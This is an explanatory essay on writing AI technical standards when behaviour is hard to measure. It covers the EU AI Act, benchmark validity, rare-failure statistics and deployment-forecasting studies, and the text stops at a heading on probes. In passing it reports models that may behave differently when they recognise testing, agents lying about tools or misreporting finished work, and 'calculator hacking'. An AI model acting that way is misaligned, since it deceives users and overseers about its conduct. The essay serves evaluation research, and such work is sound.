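# Standards for AI systems whose behaviour cannot yet be reliably measured

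## What is a technical standard, and what does it need to be able to measure?

A technical standard is a published document, agreed through a recognised body, that sets requirements, methods or definitions which others can apply and check. Standards specify, for example, the size of a screw thread or how a laboratory should test a helmet. Most are voluntary, but governments rely on them because a law can then state a general goal and leave the engineering detail to a document that specialists wrote and can revise.

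Standards bodies are now writing technical standards for artificial intelligence, and the European Union ties them closely to law. Its AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems, which are those that work in listed sensitive areas or serve as a safety component of a regulated product. Legislators amended the Act in 2026, and according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) it takes full effect in 2028. Standards are meant to turn the Act's duties into tasks that an engineer can carry out and an inspector can check. But a standard for how a product behaves requires a way to measure that behaviour, and for AI systems the methods are young and disputed.

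### Who writes standards, and how

The committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run jointly, develops international standards for AI. It dates from 2017, and the American national body, ANSI, provides its secretariat, according to ISO. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) describes the committee's programme as covering basic terminology, data, trustworthiness and use cases. The committee had six published standards in December 2020, and *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, in the iTeh catalogue, now lists 45.

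Europe's three recognised standards bodies are CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which grew out of telecommunications. In June 2021, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, which drafts the standards for the AI Act. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, also publishes standards, including one from 2021 on the transparency of autonomous systems. The US agency NIST supports this work with measurement research and guidance.

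Standards bodies follow different procedures, but the AI Standards Hub finds the same six broad stages at ISO, the IEEE, the British national body and the UN's telecommunications agency. The stages at ISO are as follows.

| Stage | What happens | What the draft needs to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies on the committee vote for three months on whether there is a need | A simple majority of participating members, with at least five that nominate experts |
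| Preparatory | A working group of experts, who act independently of their national bodies, writes drafts | Agreement among the experts |
| Committee | National members comment and vote, in several rounds if necessary | Consensus on the technical content |
| Enquiry | All ISO members comment and vote for three months | Two-thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
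| Approval | All members cast a final yes or no within two months | The same majorities |
| Publication | ISO's Central Secretariat issues the text | Nothing further |

These ballots establish only that people agree, not that a test method in the draft works. A committee can reach consensus on a method that nobody has tried in two laboratories.

Developing a standard is also slow. ISO and IEC standards usually take about three years from proposal to publication, according to *Role of Standards* (2024), an account of AI assurance by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency. The European average is six years. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation that it expects would cut that average to four years, partly by setting firmer deadlines and letting interim documents support conformity before the full standard is ready. Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal,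 according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

The making of standards is also hard to follow from outside. NTIA found that the standards people had cited to it cost more than $1,700 in total, and that at least one AI assurance draft was available only to members. More recently, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent.

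### How a voluntary document gains legal force

The simplest way to make a voluntary standard binding is through a contract. A hospital buying software can write a standard into its tender, and the supplier who signs has to meet it. Public procurement works the same way on a larger scale. Courts and legislatures can also refer to a standard, which Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* blurs the line between voluntary and binding. For example, a 1994 Act of the US Congress required every bicycle helmet made after 16 March 1995 to meet at least one of several existing voluntary standards, and a helmet that met none broke consumer safety law.

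The EU uses a more elaborate arrangement, the harmonised standard, which a European body writes at the Commission's request to support a particular law. Bisconti and Galisai describe the steps in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026). The Commission's request names the legal provisions that need support. JTC 21 drafts the text with a controlled vocabulary, in which "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. An annex maps the clauses to articles of the law, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the mapping. After the national bodies vote, the Commission reviews the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

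That citation creates a presumption of conformity. A provider who follows the standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement, and public authorities have the burden of showing otherwise, as the European Commission explains. A provider may ignore the standard, but must then produce and defend its own proof that it meets the requirement. It therefore matters a good deal whether the standard's contents justify the presumption.

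The Commission's request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 the citation of EN 18286:2026, the first AI standard to reach the Official Journal. The standard covers quality management. An international standard for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, but the Commission judged that its goals and definitions did not fit the Act.

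Someone still has to check that a product or organisation meets the requirements. The provider or a third party may do this check, which is called conformity assessment. American bicycle helmet makers certify their own products based on a "reasonable testing program". They keep the test records for at least three years after certifying the last helmet in a production lot, and must produce them within 48 hours if the regulator asks, according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Bicycle Helmets*.

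### Three types of standard, three burdens of measurement

EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 are management system standards, which govern how an organisation runs its processes. An auditor has to check whether the company has a procedure for handling risk, whether staff followed it and whether the records confirm this. People have long known how to do this, and none of these checks requires measuring the product. So a company could pass the audit even if its product behaves badly.

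A test-method standard is more demanding, since independent laboratories must be able to follow it and get comparable results. It does not need a pass mark. NTIA sees an advantage in standards that measure a risk without setting an acceptable level, because they go out of date more slowly, but it warns that compliance with them does not show that the risk is under control. A product-performance standard adds an acceptance threshold to a test method, so it needs everything a test method needs plus a justification for the threshold.

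### A bicycle helmet, link by link

A pass mark doesn't mean much until someone has defined the property, found a method that measures it, shown that different laboratories get similar results, stated how far a reading may be off, and linked the reading to harm. The US helmet rule, the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard for Bicycle Helmets* (1998), shows the work involved.

The property being measured is how violently the head stops. An instrument inside a metal headform records the peak acceleration during an impact, in multiples of gravity (g). To test a helmet, a technician straps it to a 5-kilogram headform and drops it 2 metres onto a flat steel anvil, or 1.2 metres onto anvils shaped like a hemisphere and a kerbstone. The technician first heats some helmets, chills others and soaks others in water. A helmet fails the test if it fails under any permitted combination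 of impact point, anvil and condition, so testers look for the worst combination.

It took an experiment to establish whether different laboratories would get similar results. The Commission had proposed to allow only one of the two drop rigs in common use, and manufacturers objected. Its staff then organised a comparison of three helmet models among seven laboratories, five of which tested on both rigs. For most combinations, the choice of rig made no appreciable difference. The one significant difference appeared on a single model when the second blow landed on the kerbstone anvil, a sequence the final rule excludes for other reasons. Laboratories may now use either rig.

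The same trials showed how much error to expect. Laboratories check their equipment by dropping an aluminium sphere onto a rubber pad. Each reading must fall between 380 and 425 g, and three readings may differ by at most 20 g. Helmet readings vary too. Bland, McNally and colleagues (2019), in *Development of the STAR Evaluation System for Assessing Bicycle Helmet Protective Performance*, used a different rig and found that repeat drops differed by 4.6% on average in peak acceleration. For a helmet that reads 290 g, that is about 13 g, enough to put it over a limit of 300 g. The Commission lists readings very close to the limit as a possible reason to retest.

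An impact of 300 g, the pass mark, carries a risk of more than 50% of skull fracture or severe brain injury, according to Bland and colleagues, so passing the test is far from a guarantee of safety. But evidence from real crashes suggests that helmets help. Thompson, Rivara and Thompson studied about 3,400 injured cyclists in the Seattle area and reported in 1996 that helmet use was associated with a 69% lower risk of head injury and a 74% lower risk of severe brain injury. They compared cyclists with head injuries to cyclists with other injuries at the same emergency rooms, which shows an association and does not test the 300 g figure.

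The 300 g limit came from earlier voluntary standards. In 1995 the Commission proposed a stricter limit of 250 g for children under five, tested with a lighter headform. In a simple model, the helmet liner is a spring of stiffness *k* that stops a head of mass *m* arriving at speed *V*. Peak acceleration is then *V*√(*k*/*m*), and the liner crushes by a distance of *V*√(*m*/*k*). A lower limit requires a softer liner, which helps in a mild crash but crushes further, and in a severe crash it may flatten completely and stop protecting the head. To choose between the limits, the Commission needed to know whether small children were being hurt in helmets with barely dented liners or flattened ones. It had no data on this, so it kept 300 g for everyone. Although its instruments were good, the Commission would not defend a new limit without evidence linking the measurements to harm.

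Even this well-developed test covers only the harm its designers had in mind. It drops the head in a straight line, but a cyclist's head usually strikes at an angle and twists, and twisting plays a large part in concussion. Bland and colleagues dropped thirty helmet models, all certified under the US rule, onto a 45-degree anvil. Their score, an estimate of how often a set of realistic impacts would cause concussion, ranged from 10.9 for the best helmet to 25.3 for the worst. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The official test has it for skull fracture but much less of it for concussion.

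### Where an AI system breaks the chain

An engineer can cut open a helmet to examine the foam that protects the wearer, and can often trace a fault in ordinary software to a line of code. In a large language model, the code mostly specifies how to do arithmetic on billions of numbers, and the behaviour depends on those numbers, which are set during training rather than written by a programmer. Bisconti and Galisai argue that many AI systems have no mechanistic explanation that engineers would accept as proof of safety, so the evidence has to come from tests, statistics and structured argument. Training data might also help explain a system's behaviour, but providers often rely on data that others collected and poorly documented.

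The same model can also give different answers to the same input on different runs. A laboratory can suppress much of this variation by fixing the random seed and the hardware and software versions, but the system it tests may then no longer resemble the one customers use. Bisconti and Galisai would redefine reproducibility to mean that the measured property stays stable under controlled variation, and would have laboratories report the spread across runs and machines. This is sensible, and similar to the helmet rule's band of 380 to 425 g. But someone still has to decide how much variation is tolerable, which requires knowing how the variation affects people.

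A helmet tester looks for the worst case across three anvils, four conditions and a bounded patch of shell. An AI system has far more possible inputs. A hundred-word request drawn from a vocabulary of ten thousand words has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible forms, and although nearly all of them are gibberish, there are still far too many sensible ones to try. Testers therefore use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Bisconti and Galisai note that these often reward surface pattern matching and that small changes in the data can cause large drops in performance. Abdu and Jacobs give GPT-4's passing score on the bar exam as a familiar example of weak construct validity, since passing the exam is different from practising law. They also observe that in other fields evaluators check a product against a standard people have already deliberated over, while in AI the evaluations came first and are used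 in place of a standard. Because there is so little agreement on which test suits which purpose, a company can choose one that makes its system look good.

Updates cause another problem. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's guidance still gives the 300 g limit from 1998, and a helmet on the shelf does not change after testing. A provider may retrain or adjust an AI model many times a year, and a test result applies only to the version tested. Repeating the full evaluation each time could cost too much, so a standard has to specify which changes call for a new assessment, which requires predicting which changes matter.

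The last links, harm and the pass mark, are harder to establish because AI is usually one component of something larger. A program that predicts machine failure does little damage by itself, but the risk depends on how maintenance staff respond to its warnings and whether false alarms lead them to ignore it. The tolerable error also varies by use. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They conclude that general AI standards should supply methods and sector standards should supply thresholds.

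The paper makes an argument but reports no measurements. The division of labour looks right, but it shifts the hardest step rather than removing it. A committee on clinical AI would still need data linking test scores to patient harm. The helmet regulator lacked that kind of data for small children, even after years of work on a much simpler object.

### Three meanings of "cannot yet be observed"

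People who say that an AI system's behaviour cannot yet be observed may have any of three problems in mind, and the remedies differ.

Sometimes testers can see a system's outputs but have seen too few of them. Suppose a thousand independent trials produce no failures. The true failure rate *p* could still be about 0.3%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, is about 5%. At a million requests a day, that would mean about three thousand failures daily. More trials without a failure would lower the figure, but it applies to real use only if the trials resemble real use.

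A different problem is how to interpret a model's internal state. A developer with full access can record every number a model computes on its way to an answer. But there is no agreed way to tell from those numbers whether the model is, for example, relying on a patient's postcode when it should be using the scan, and collecting more recordings does not solve this.

Some of the behaviour a standard would need to measure has not happened yet. Users will put a system to purposes its makers did not foresee and connect it to tools that did not exist when it was tested. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that it was hard to understand fully what bad behaviours a system is capable of "without broadly deploying it to users". Abdu and Jacobs, who quote the testimony, read it as a case for delaying regulation and for keeping industry expertise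 at the centre. They may be right about its effect, but the difficulty is real regardless of who points it out. Helmet regulators could rely on decades of crash data because cyclists still fall in much the same way, but new AI systems have no comparable record. For systems whose safe limits nobody knows, Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards require release in stages, with monitoring for early signs of harm, which would mean that the missing evidence comes from the first people to use the system.

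## How well can tests of an AI system's outputs predict its behaviour?

A test before release is useful to a standard only if the result still holds once people use the system. Whether it will is still an open question in the field, according to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which measures the capabilities and risks of leading AI models. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, which lists open questions for CAISI, Keller, Steed and Bergman observe that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid.

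Suppose a hospital is choosing a program that suggests diagnoses, and the vendor reports that it got 91% of 200 test cases right. CAISI's questions all apply to that score. One is about construct validity, since the cases may be exam questions that list every relevant symptom, whereas a doctor has to find the symptoms out. Another is about generalisation, since the cases may come from younger patients than the hospital treats. A third is about uncertainty, since with 200 cases the margin of error is about four points either way, and a rival that scored 89% may be just as good. The hospital also needs a baseline, because 91% is poor if its own doctors reach 95% on the same cases and excellent if they reach 70%. Finally, the score doesn't measure what happens to patients. That has to be measured in the field, because doctors may overrule the program when it is right or trust it when it is wrong.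 Evaluators often neglect field studies, according to Keller, Steed and Bergman.

### What a score stands for

Researchers cannot measure mathematical reasoning directly. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, compares this problem with psychology, where researchers infer intelligence or extraversion from answers to test items. Psychologists have ways to check such inferences, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies them to AI. If benchmarks for mathematical reasoning such as MATH, FrontierMath and AIME 2024 all measure the same ability, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the others (convergent validity). Their scores should also track each other more closely than they track scores on other tasks, such as translation (discriminant validity). Otherwise, the maths benchmarks might only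 show that some models are better at everything.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) is a systematic review of 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. It warns that weak links between a benchmark's tasks and the quality it is supposed to measure can misdirect policy as well as research.

Safety is harder to define than success in mathematics, because people disagree about what counts as harm. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, coding each by hand for the risks it covers, how it quantifies them and how its scores relate to the world outside the test. Only 79 (38%) explicitly base their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard, and in the rest the designers more or less decide what "safe" means.

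In 143 benchmarks (68%), the tester sends one message and scores one reply. Such a test can't show how a system responds when a teenager in distress only hints at self-harm at first and reveals more over several messages. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly on the share of passes and failures, which counts a rude remark and a dangerous instruction the same. Just 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. About 81% of the benchmarks cover only risks that the designers had defined in advance.

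Yu and colleagues call their counts indicative rather than precise because they coded by hand. The survey also gives every benchmark equal weight, so it is a better guide to what researchers have published than to what large developers run. Still, if a standard only required providers to "use a recognised safety benchmark", they would be choosing from these benchmarks.

A score also doesn't measure how often the tested situation arises. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real conversations that contain such requests. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 84.8% of sexual ones. In WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, self-harm accounts for 0.05% of queries and sexual content for 5.9%. The formula gives about one unrefused request in 90,000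 queries for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content. The paper prints a figure for sexual content about seven times lower, which does not follow from its own formula. The calculation is a clear improvement on the raw score, but it assumes that real users word their requests much as benchmark designers do.

### From a fixed set of questions to all similar questions

Even a valid benchmark is only a sample of the possible questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST report AI 800-3) separates two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is how often a model correctly answers the benchmark's fixed set of questions, while generalised accuracy is how often it would answer correctly across the wider population of similar questions.

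A test score has different margins of error as an estimate of benchmark accuracy and of generalised accuracy. Suppose a tester draws *n* questions at random and asks each one *K* times, and let *p*ᵢ be the chance that the model gets question *i* right on one attempt. As an estimate of benchmark accuracy, the score has a variance of *W*/(*nK*), where *W* is the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) and reflects how inconsistently the model answers the same question. As an estimate of generalised accuracy, it has a variance of *W*/(*nK*) + *B*/*n*, where *B* is the variance of *p*ᵢ across questions. Asking each question more often shrinks only the *W* term, so the tester needs more questions to shrink the *B* term.

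A model that always answers the same 160 questions correctly on a 200-question benchmark has a benchmark accuracy of 80%, with no uncertainty. Its generalised accuracy, meaning its accuracy across all questions of that kind, is uncertain by about 5.5 points either way, however many times the tester repeats the run. If a model instead had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, one run would leave the same 5.5-point margin, but ten runs would cut it to under 2 points.

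Some systems fail on certain inputs every time, while others fail on any input now and then, and real models show both patterns. NIST's summary of its findings, *New Report*, describes two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other asks whether logical arguments are valid. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but their results varied more from one table question to the next. A buyer would care about this difference, but the average score doesn't show it.

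The NIST team tested 22 large language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). It analysed the answers with generalised linear mixed models, a method common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In its simplest form, the method assumes that

log(*p*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = *a*ⱼ − *d*ᵢ,

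where *a*ⱼ is the ability of model *j* and *d*ᵢ the difficulty of question *i*. The difficulties follow a common distribution, such as a bell curve, so the answers of all 22 models help to estimate how hard each question is.

On GPQA-Diamond, the choice of method hardly changed the accuracy figures, but it did change their margins of error. Evaluators often base the margin on the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST, this makes the margin much too wide for benchmark accuracy. For generalised accuracy, the method is valid but imprecise. Repeating each question narrows the margin, and the mixed model narrows it further. Even so, generalised accuracy had wider margins than benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population of questions. If a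 regulator ranked two such models by their scores, the order could reverse on a new set of questions.

The mixed model is more precise because it makes more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check against the data. It also works best when many AI models are given the same test, as Future Ethics' *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do* notes in a digest of the report. A conformity assessment usually concerns one product, so the laboratory would need results from others.

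The analysis also showed that question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the 22 models. A worst-case test made up of questions that people find hard may therefore miss the ones an AI system fails, whereas helmet testers know roughly where a helmet is weak.

Generalised accuracy still does not directly measure how a system behaves in use. Specialists write the questions for a science benchmark rather than sampling them at random from what scientists ask at work, so the "similar questions" in the definition are other exam questions.

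### How many tests a rare failure needs

For many safety questions, average accuracy matters less than whether a serious failure is rare enough. Here the arithmetic is simple and discouraging. A thousand clean trials still leave room for a failure rate of about 0.3%, and the same reasoning works for any number *n* of independent tests: the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives

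*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. To show that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million tests with no failures. If one test fails, the 3 becomes about 4.7, and the tester needs about 4.7 million tests.

Estimating a failure rate takes more tests than showing that it is below a limit. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the margin of error for a rare failure as *z*√(*p*/*n*), where *p* is the failure rate, *n* is the number of tests, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To estimate a rate of one in 10,000 to within a fifth of its value, a tester would need nearly a million tests.

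In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how strongly a clean result favours the possibility that a model does harm at half a given rate over the possibility that it does harm at the full rate. AdvBench, a well-known benchmark, has 520 prompts.

| Harm rate | Clean tests needed to rule it out with 95% confidence | Factor by which 520 clean results shift the odds towards half that rate |
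|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 13.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 1.03 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 1.003 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 1.0003 |

A factor of 1 would mean that the result provided no information. So 520 clean answers are good evidence about a harm that would occur once in 100 requests, but almost no evidence about one that would occur once in 100,000. At the lower rate, a single harmful output provides about 266 times as much evidence as all 520 clean answers together, measured on a logarithmic scale. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. For these rare harms, Kaur recommends that regulators stop asking for bigger benchmarks and require other kinds of evidence.

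Skilled attackers can do better than a fixed list of prompts. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system misbehave, and Kaur shows that the value of an attack as evidence depends on how much its success rate differs between safe and unsafe models. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed attack is then as informative as about 4,400 prompts that reveal no harm, when the harm being tested for occurs once in a thousand prompts. If the attack succeeds 90% of the time against both, a failure is no evidence either way. Kaur made up these rates for illustration. To measure real ones, a laboratory would need models it already knew to be safe or unsafe, and whether a model is safe is much of what it is trying to find out.

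### Why real tests fall short of the formula

The 3/*n* rule holds for independent tests that reflect the mix of situations in real use. Tests of AI systems usually break both conditions.

Testers often write one prompt and generate many variations on it. A model that handles the original safely will probably handle most of the variations too, so they add little evidence. Statisticians correct for this by counting *n* tests in groups of *m* as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent tests, where *ρ* is the correlation within a group. With a correlation of 0.5, 10,000 tests made up of 100 prompts in 100 variations each are equivalent to about 198 independent tests. If the model passes them all, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1.5%, rather than the 0.03% that 10,000 independent tests would give. Kaur adds that a model may recognise that it is being tested and adopt one cautious policy throughout,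 in which case testers who run more tests will mostly observe the same policy again.

Asking a model many different questions once each can miss harmful answers, because its answers vary from run to run. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models that their developers had trained to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer. Over 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

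Some of that rise may come from errors by the automated judge that scored the answers. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would wrongly flag at least one answer for 63% of requests. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so unless false alarms are much more common for some models than others, most of the increase for Llama-3.1-8B is real. Leading commercial systems may do better than these models, though they also answer far more requests.

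Angell and colleagues found that rephrasing a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, notes that evaluations of an AI system's values can give very different results depending on simple features of the experiment.

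Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then weighting each answer by how likely the real model would be to produce it. This matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside laboratories often lack. It also estimates the risk for a given request, but not which requests people will send.

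More testing does not show whether the tests represent real use. Suppose the tests cover 99% of real situations and the system never fails in those, but it fails one time in ten in the remaining 1%. Its true failure rate is one in a thousand, and three million passed tests would not reveal that. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* observes that engineers often already have test cases, but that these do not follow the distribution of real use.

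One response is to limit the claim to a stated operating domain. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a certificate that puts an upper bound on a system's failure probability within that domain, and leaves a separate detector to flag inputs from outside it. This could work well for a machine that sorts parcels, but the domain seems hard to define for a chatbot that the public can ask about anything.

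### Forecasts compared with what happened

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether tests predict behaviour in use. It compares OpenAI's forecasts for its own models with what the models did after release. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader, GPT-5 Thinking, then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies became the forecast. After release, the researchers ran the same check on real traffic. The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

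The team compared the simulation with a set of tests that OpenAI publishes with its models, built from difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), while the difficult prompts predicted it in 7 (54%), about as well as chance.

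| Misbehaviour and release | Real rate per 100,000 replies, before and after | Simulation's forecast | Failure rate on difficult prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 0.1 to 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.0% to 0.0% |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 35.2 to 19.7 | 14.3 | 1.8% to 4.1% |
| Harassment, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 32.0 to 70.4 | 38.6 | 24.1% to 29.4% |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 53.0 to 88.7 | 37.8 | 6.6% to 3.9% |

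A regulator who relied on the difficult prompts would have concluded that GPT-5.1 was worse than its predecessor on violent wrongdoing, although it was better in ordinary use. For sexual content, both methods got the direction of the change wrong.

The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were usually close, with a median error of 1.5 times. For a real rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the live one. They estimate that the largest error would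 have been about 2.5 times if the two had matched perfectly.

However, assuming that each misbehaviour stays as common as it was with the previous model takes far fewer resources and did about as well overall. The team had predicted that simulation would do better. For GPT-5.4, simulation was closer in only 11 of 20 categories, and on average it was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, but nobody knows which categories those are until after release. The result makes sense because successive models from one company often behave alike. A forecast can therefore look accurate simply because little has changed.

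The success rate also comes from only 13 cases, and 12 successes in 13 are compatible with a true rate as low as 64%. The team revised its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, though before looking at the outcomes, and made the other forecasts in hindsight. The traffic excludes business customers, OpenAI's coding product and any conversation with an attached file. Most important for a standard, the same AI grader scored both the forecast and the outcome. If it misses some kind of harm, it will miss it both times, and the two scores will still match. The study shows that OpenAI can predict its grader's scores, but people would have to check separately how well those scores match harm to users.

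Even at this scale, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million, but it would happen about a hundred times a day in a system that has a billion conversations daily.

An AI system's behaviour can also change over time. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more during the life of one model than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting instructions and other settings after launch. An inspector could therefore measure the same product correctly in two different months and get different results.

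Outside inspectors also lack access to the private conversations on which these forecasts are based. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with about 100,000 public conversations from WildChat, which date from 2023 and 2024. Most forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In the main study, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. The WildChat forecasts identified the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This makes public data a useful start for outsiders, but the forecasts are too rough to judge whether a system meets a pass mark.

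The public data were much less useful for predicting failures involving agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as browsers and code editors. For six categories of these failures, including lying about tools and misreporting finished work, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger than for the other categories. Old chat logs contain little of this work, but much of the use of AI is moving towards it.

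Developers can also simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues did this for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, using one model to imitate the tools' responses. Another model then tried to pick out the real session. At first it chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time, but this rose to 49.5% when the imitator could consult the original session, the code and records of past tool responses. A rate of 50% would mean that the two were indistinguishable. The imitation therefore looks real to a model, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than a correct forecast.

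### What tests already measure well

Tests work best on bounded tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with a single numerical solution. Grading these tasks needs no judgement, and the statistics in AI 800-3 cover the remaining error. The scores are also consistent with one another. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes an attempt to predict a new model's benchmark scores from a few known ones. When the number of known scores rose from one to ten, the median error fell from 12.0 points to 3.7 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 7.3 to 2.4 for GPT-4.1. This consistency helps in building a stable measure of general capability, but benchmarks that predict each other this well may lack discriminant validity, meaning that they may not measure separate abilities.

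Simulated use is also good at finding ordinary engineering faults. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a team that screened customer-service agents with batches of 100 simulated conversations, running each batch in under ten minutes. The screening caught agents that failed to call their tools correctly and a server that lacked the component for reading such calls. The team replaced any tool that could change a customer's records with a stand-in, so the screening did not test what the agents would do to real records. A standard could require a screen like this today, because the faults are frequent and easy to recognise, and an engineer can confirm each one.

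Comparisons between models may be more reliable than absolute rates. Sheahan and Carroll used an OpenAI model to judge replies by 15 models from four companies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations designed to provoke serious misconduct. Although the two tests were very different, the rankings agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs among the 11 models that appeared in both. The judge may favour OpenAI's models, and the second judge that Sheahan and Carroll used as a check was also an OpenAI model. They offer two explanations for the agreement and do not choose between them. Everyday chat may reveal a general tendency that also affects behaviour when the stakes are high. Or the Petri scores may mostly reflect common faults, such as giving in too easily to users, in which case neither ranking reveals much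 about the rare failures that Petri's designers set out to find.

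## Can an AI system's internal state be measured?

Tests of a system's outputs can miss rare failures, so some researchers look inside the model for signs of problems. They can inspect its weights, the numbers set during training, and its activations, the numbers it computes from the weights each time it processes an input. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this text, which researchers call the chain of thought.

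A draft ISO/IEC specification on explainability (2025) distinguishes a lack of access from a lack of understanding. A system is a "closed box" if people can access only its outputs, and an "opaque box" if even someone with full access cannot understand how it makes decisions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) studies Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers. Each layer turns every token (a word or part of one) into a list of 2,304 numbers, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces about 60 million unlabelled numbers.

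Most outsiders cannot see inside the leading commercial models either, because developers rarely share weights or activations and sometimes withhold the models' reasoning too. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had the full chain of thought for only three of the four models in a case study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Those three were Anthropic's, and the fourth was OpenAI's GPT-5.

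### Probes trained on activations

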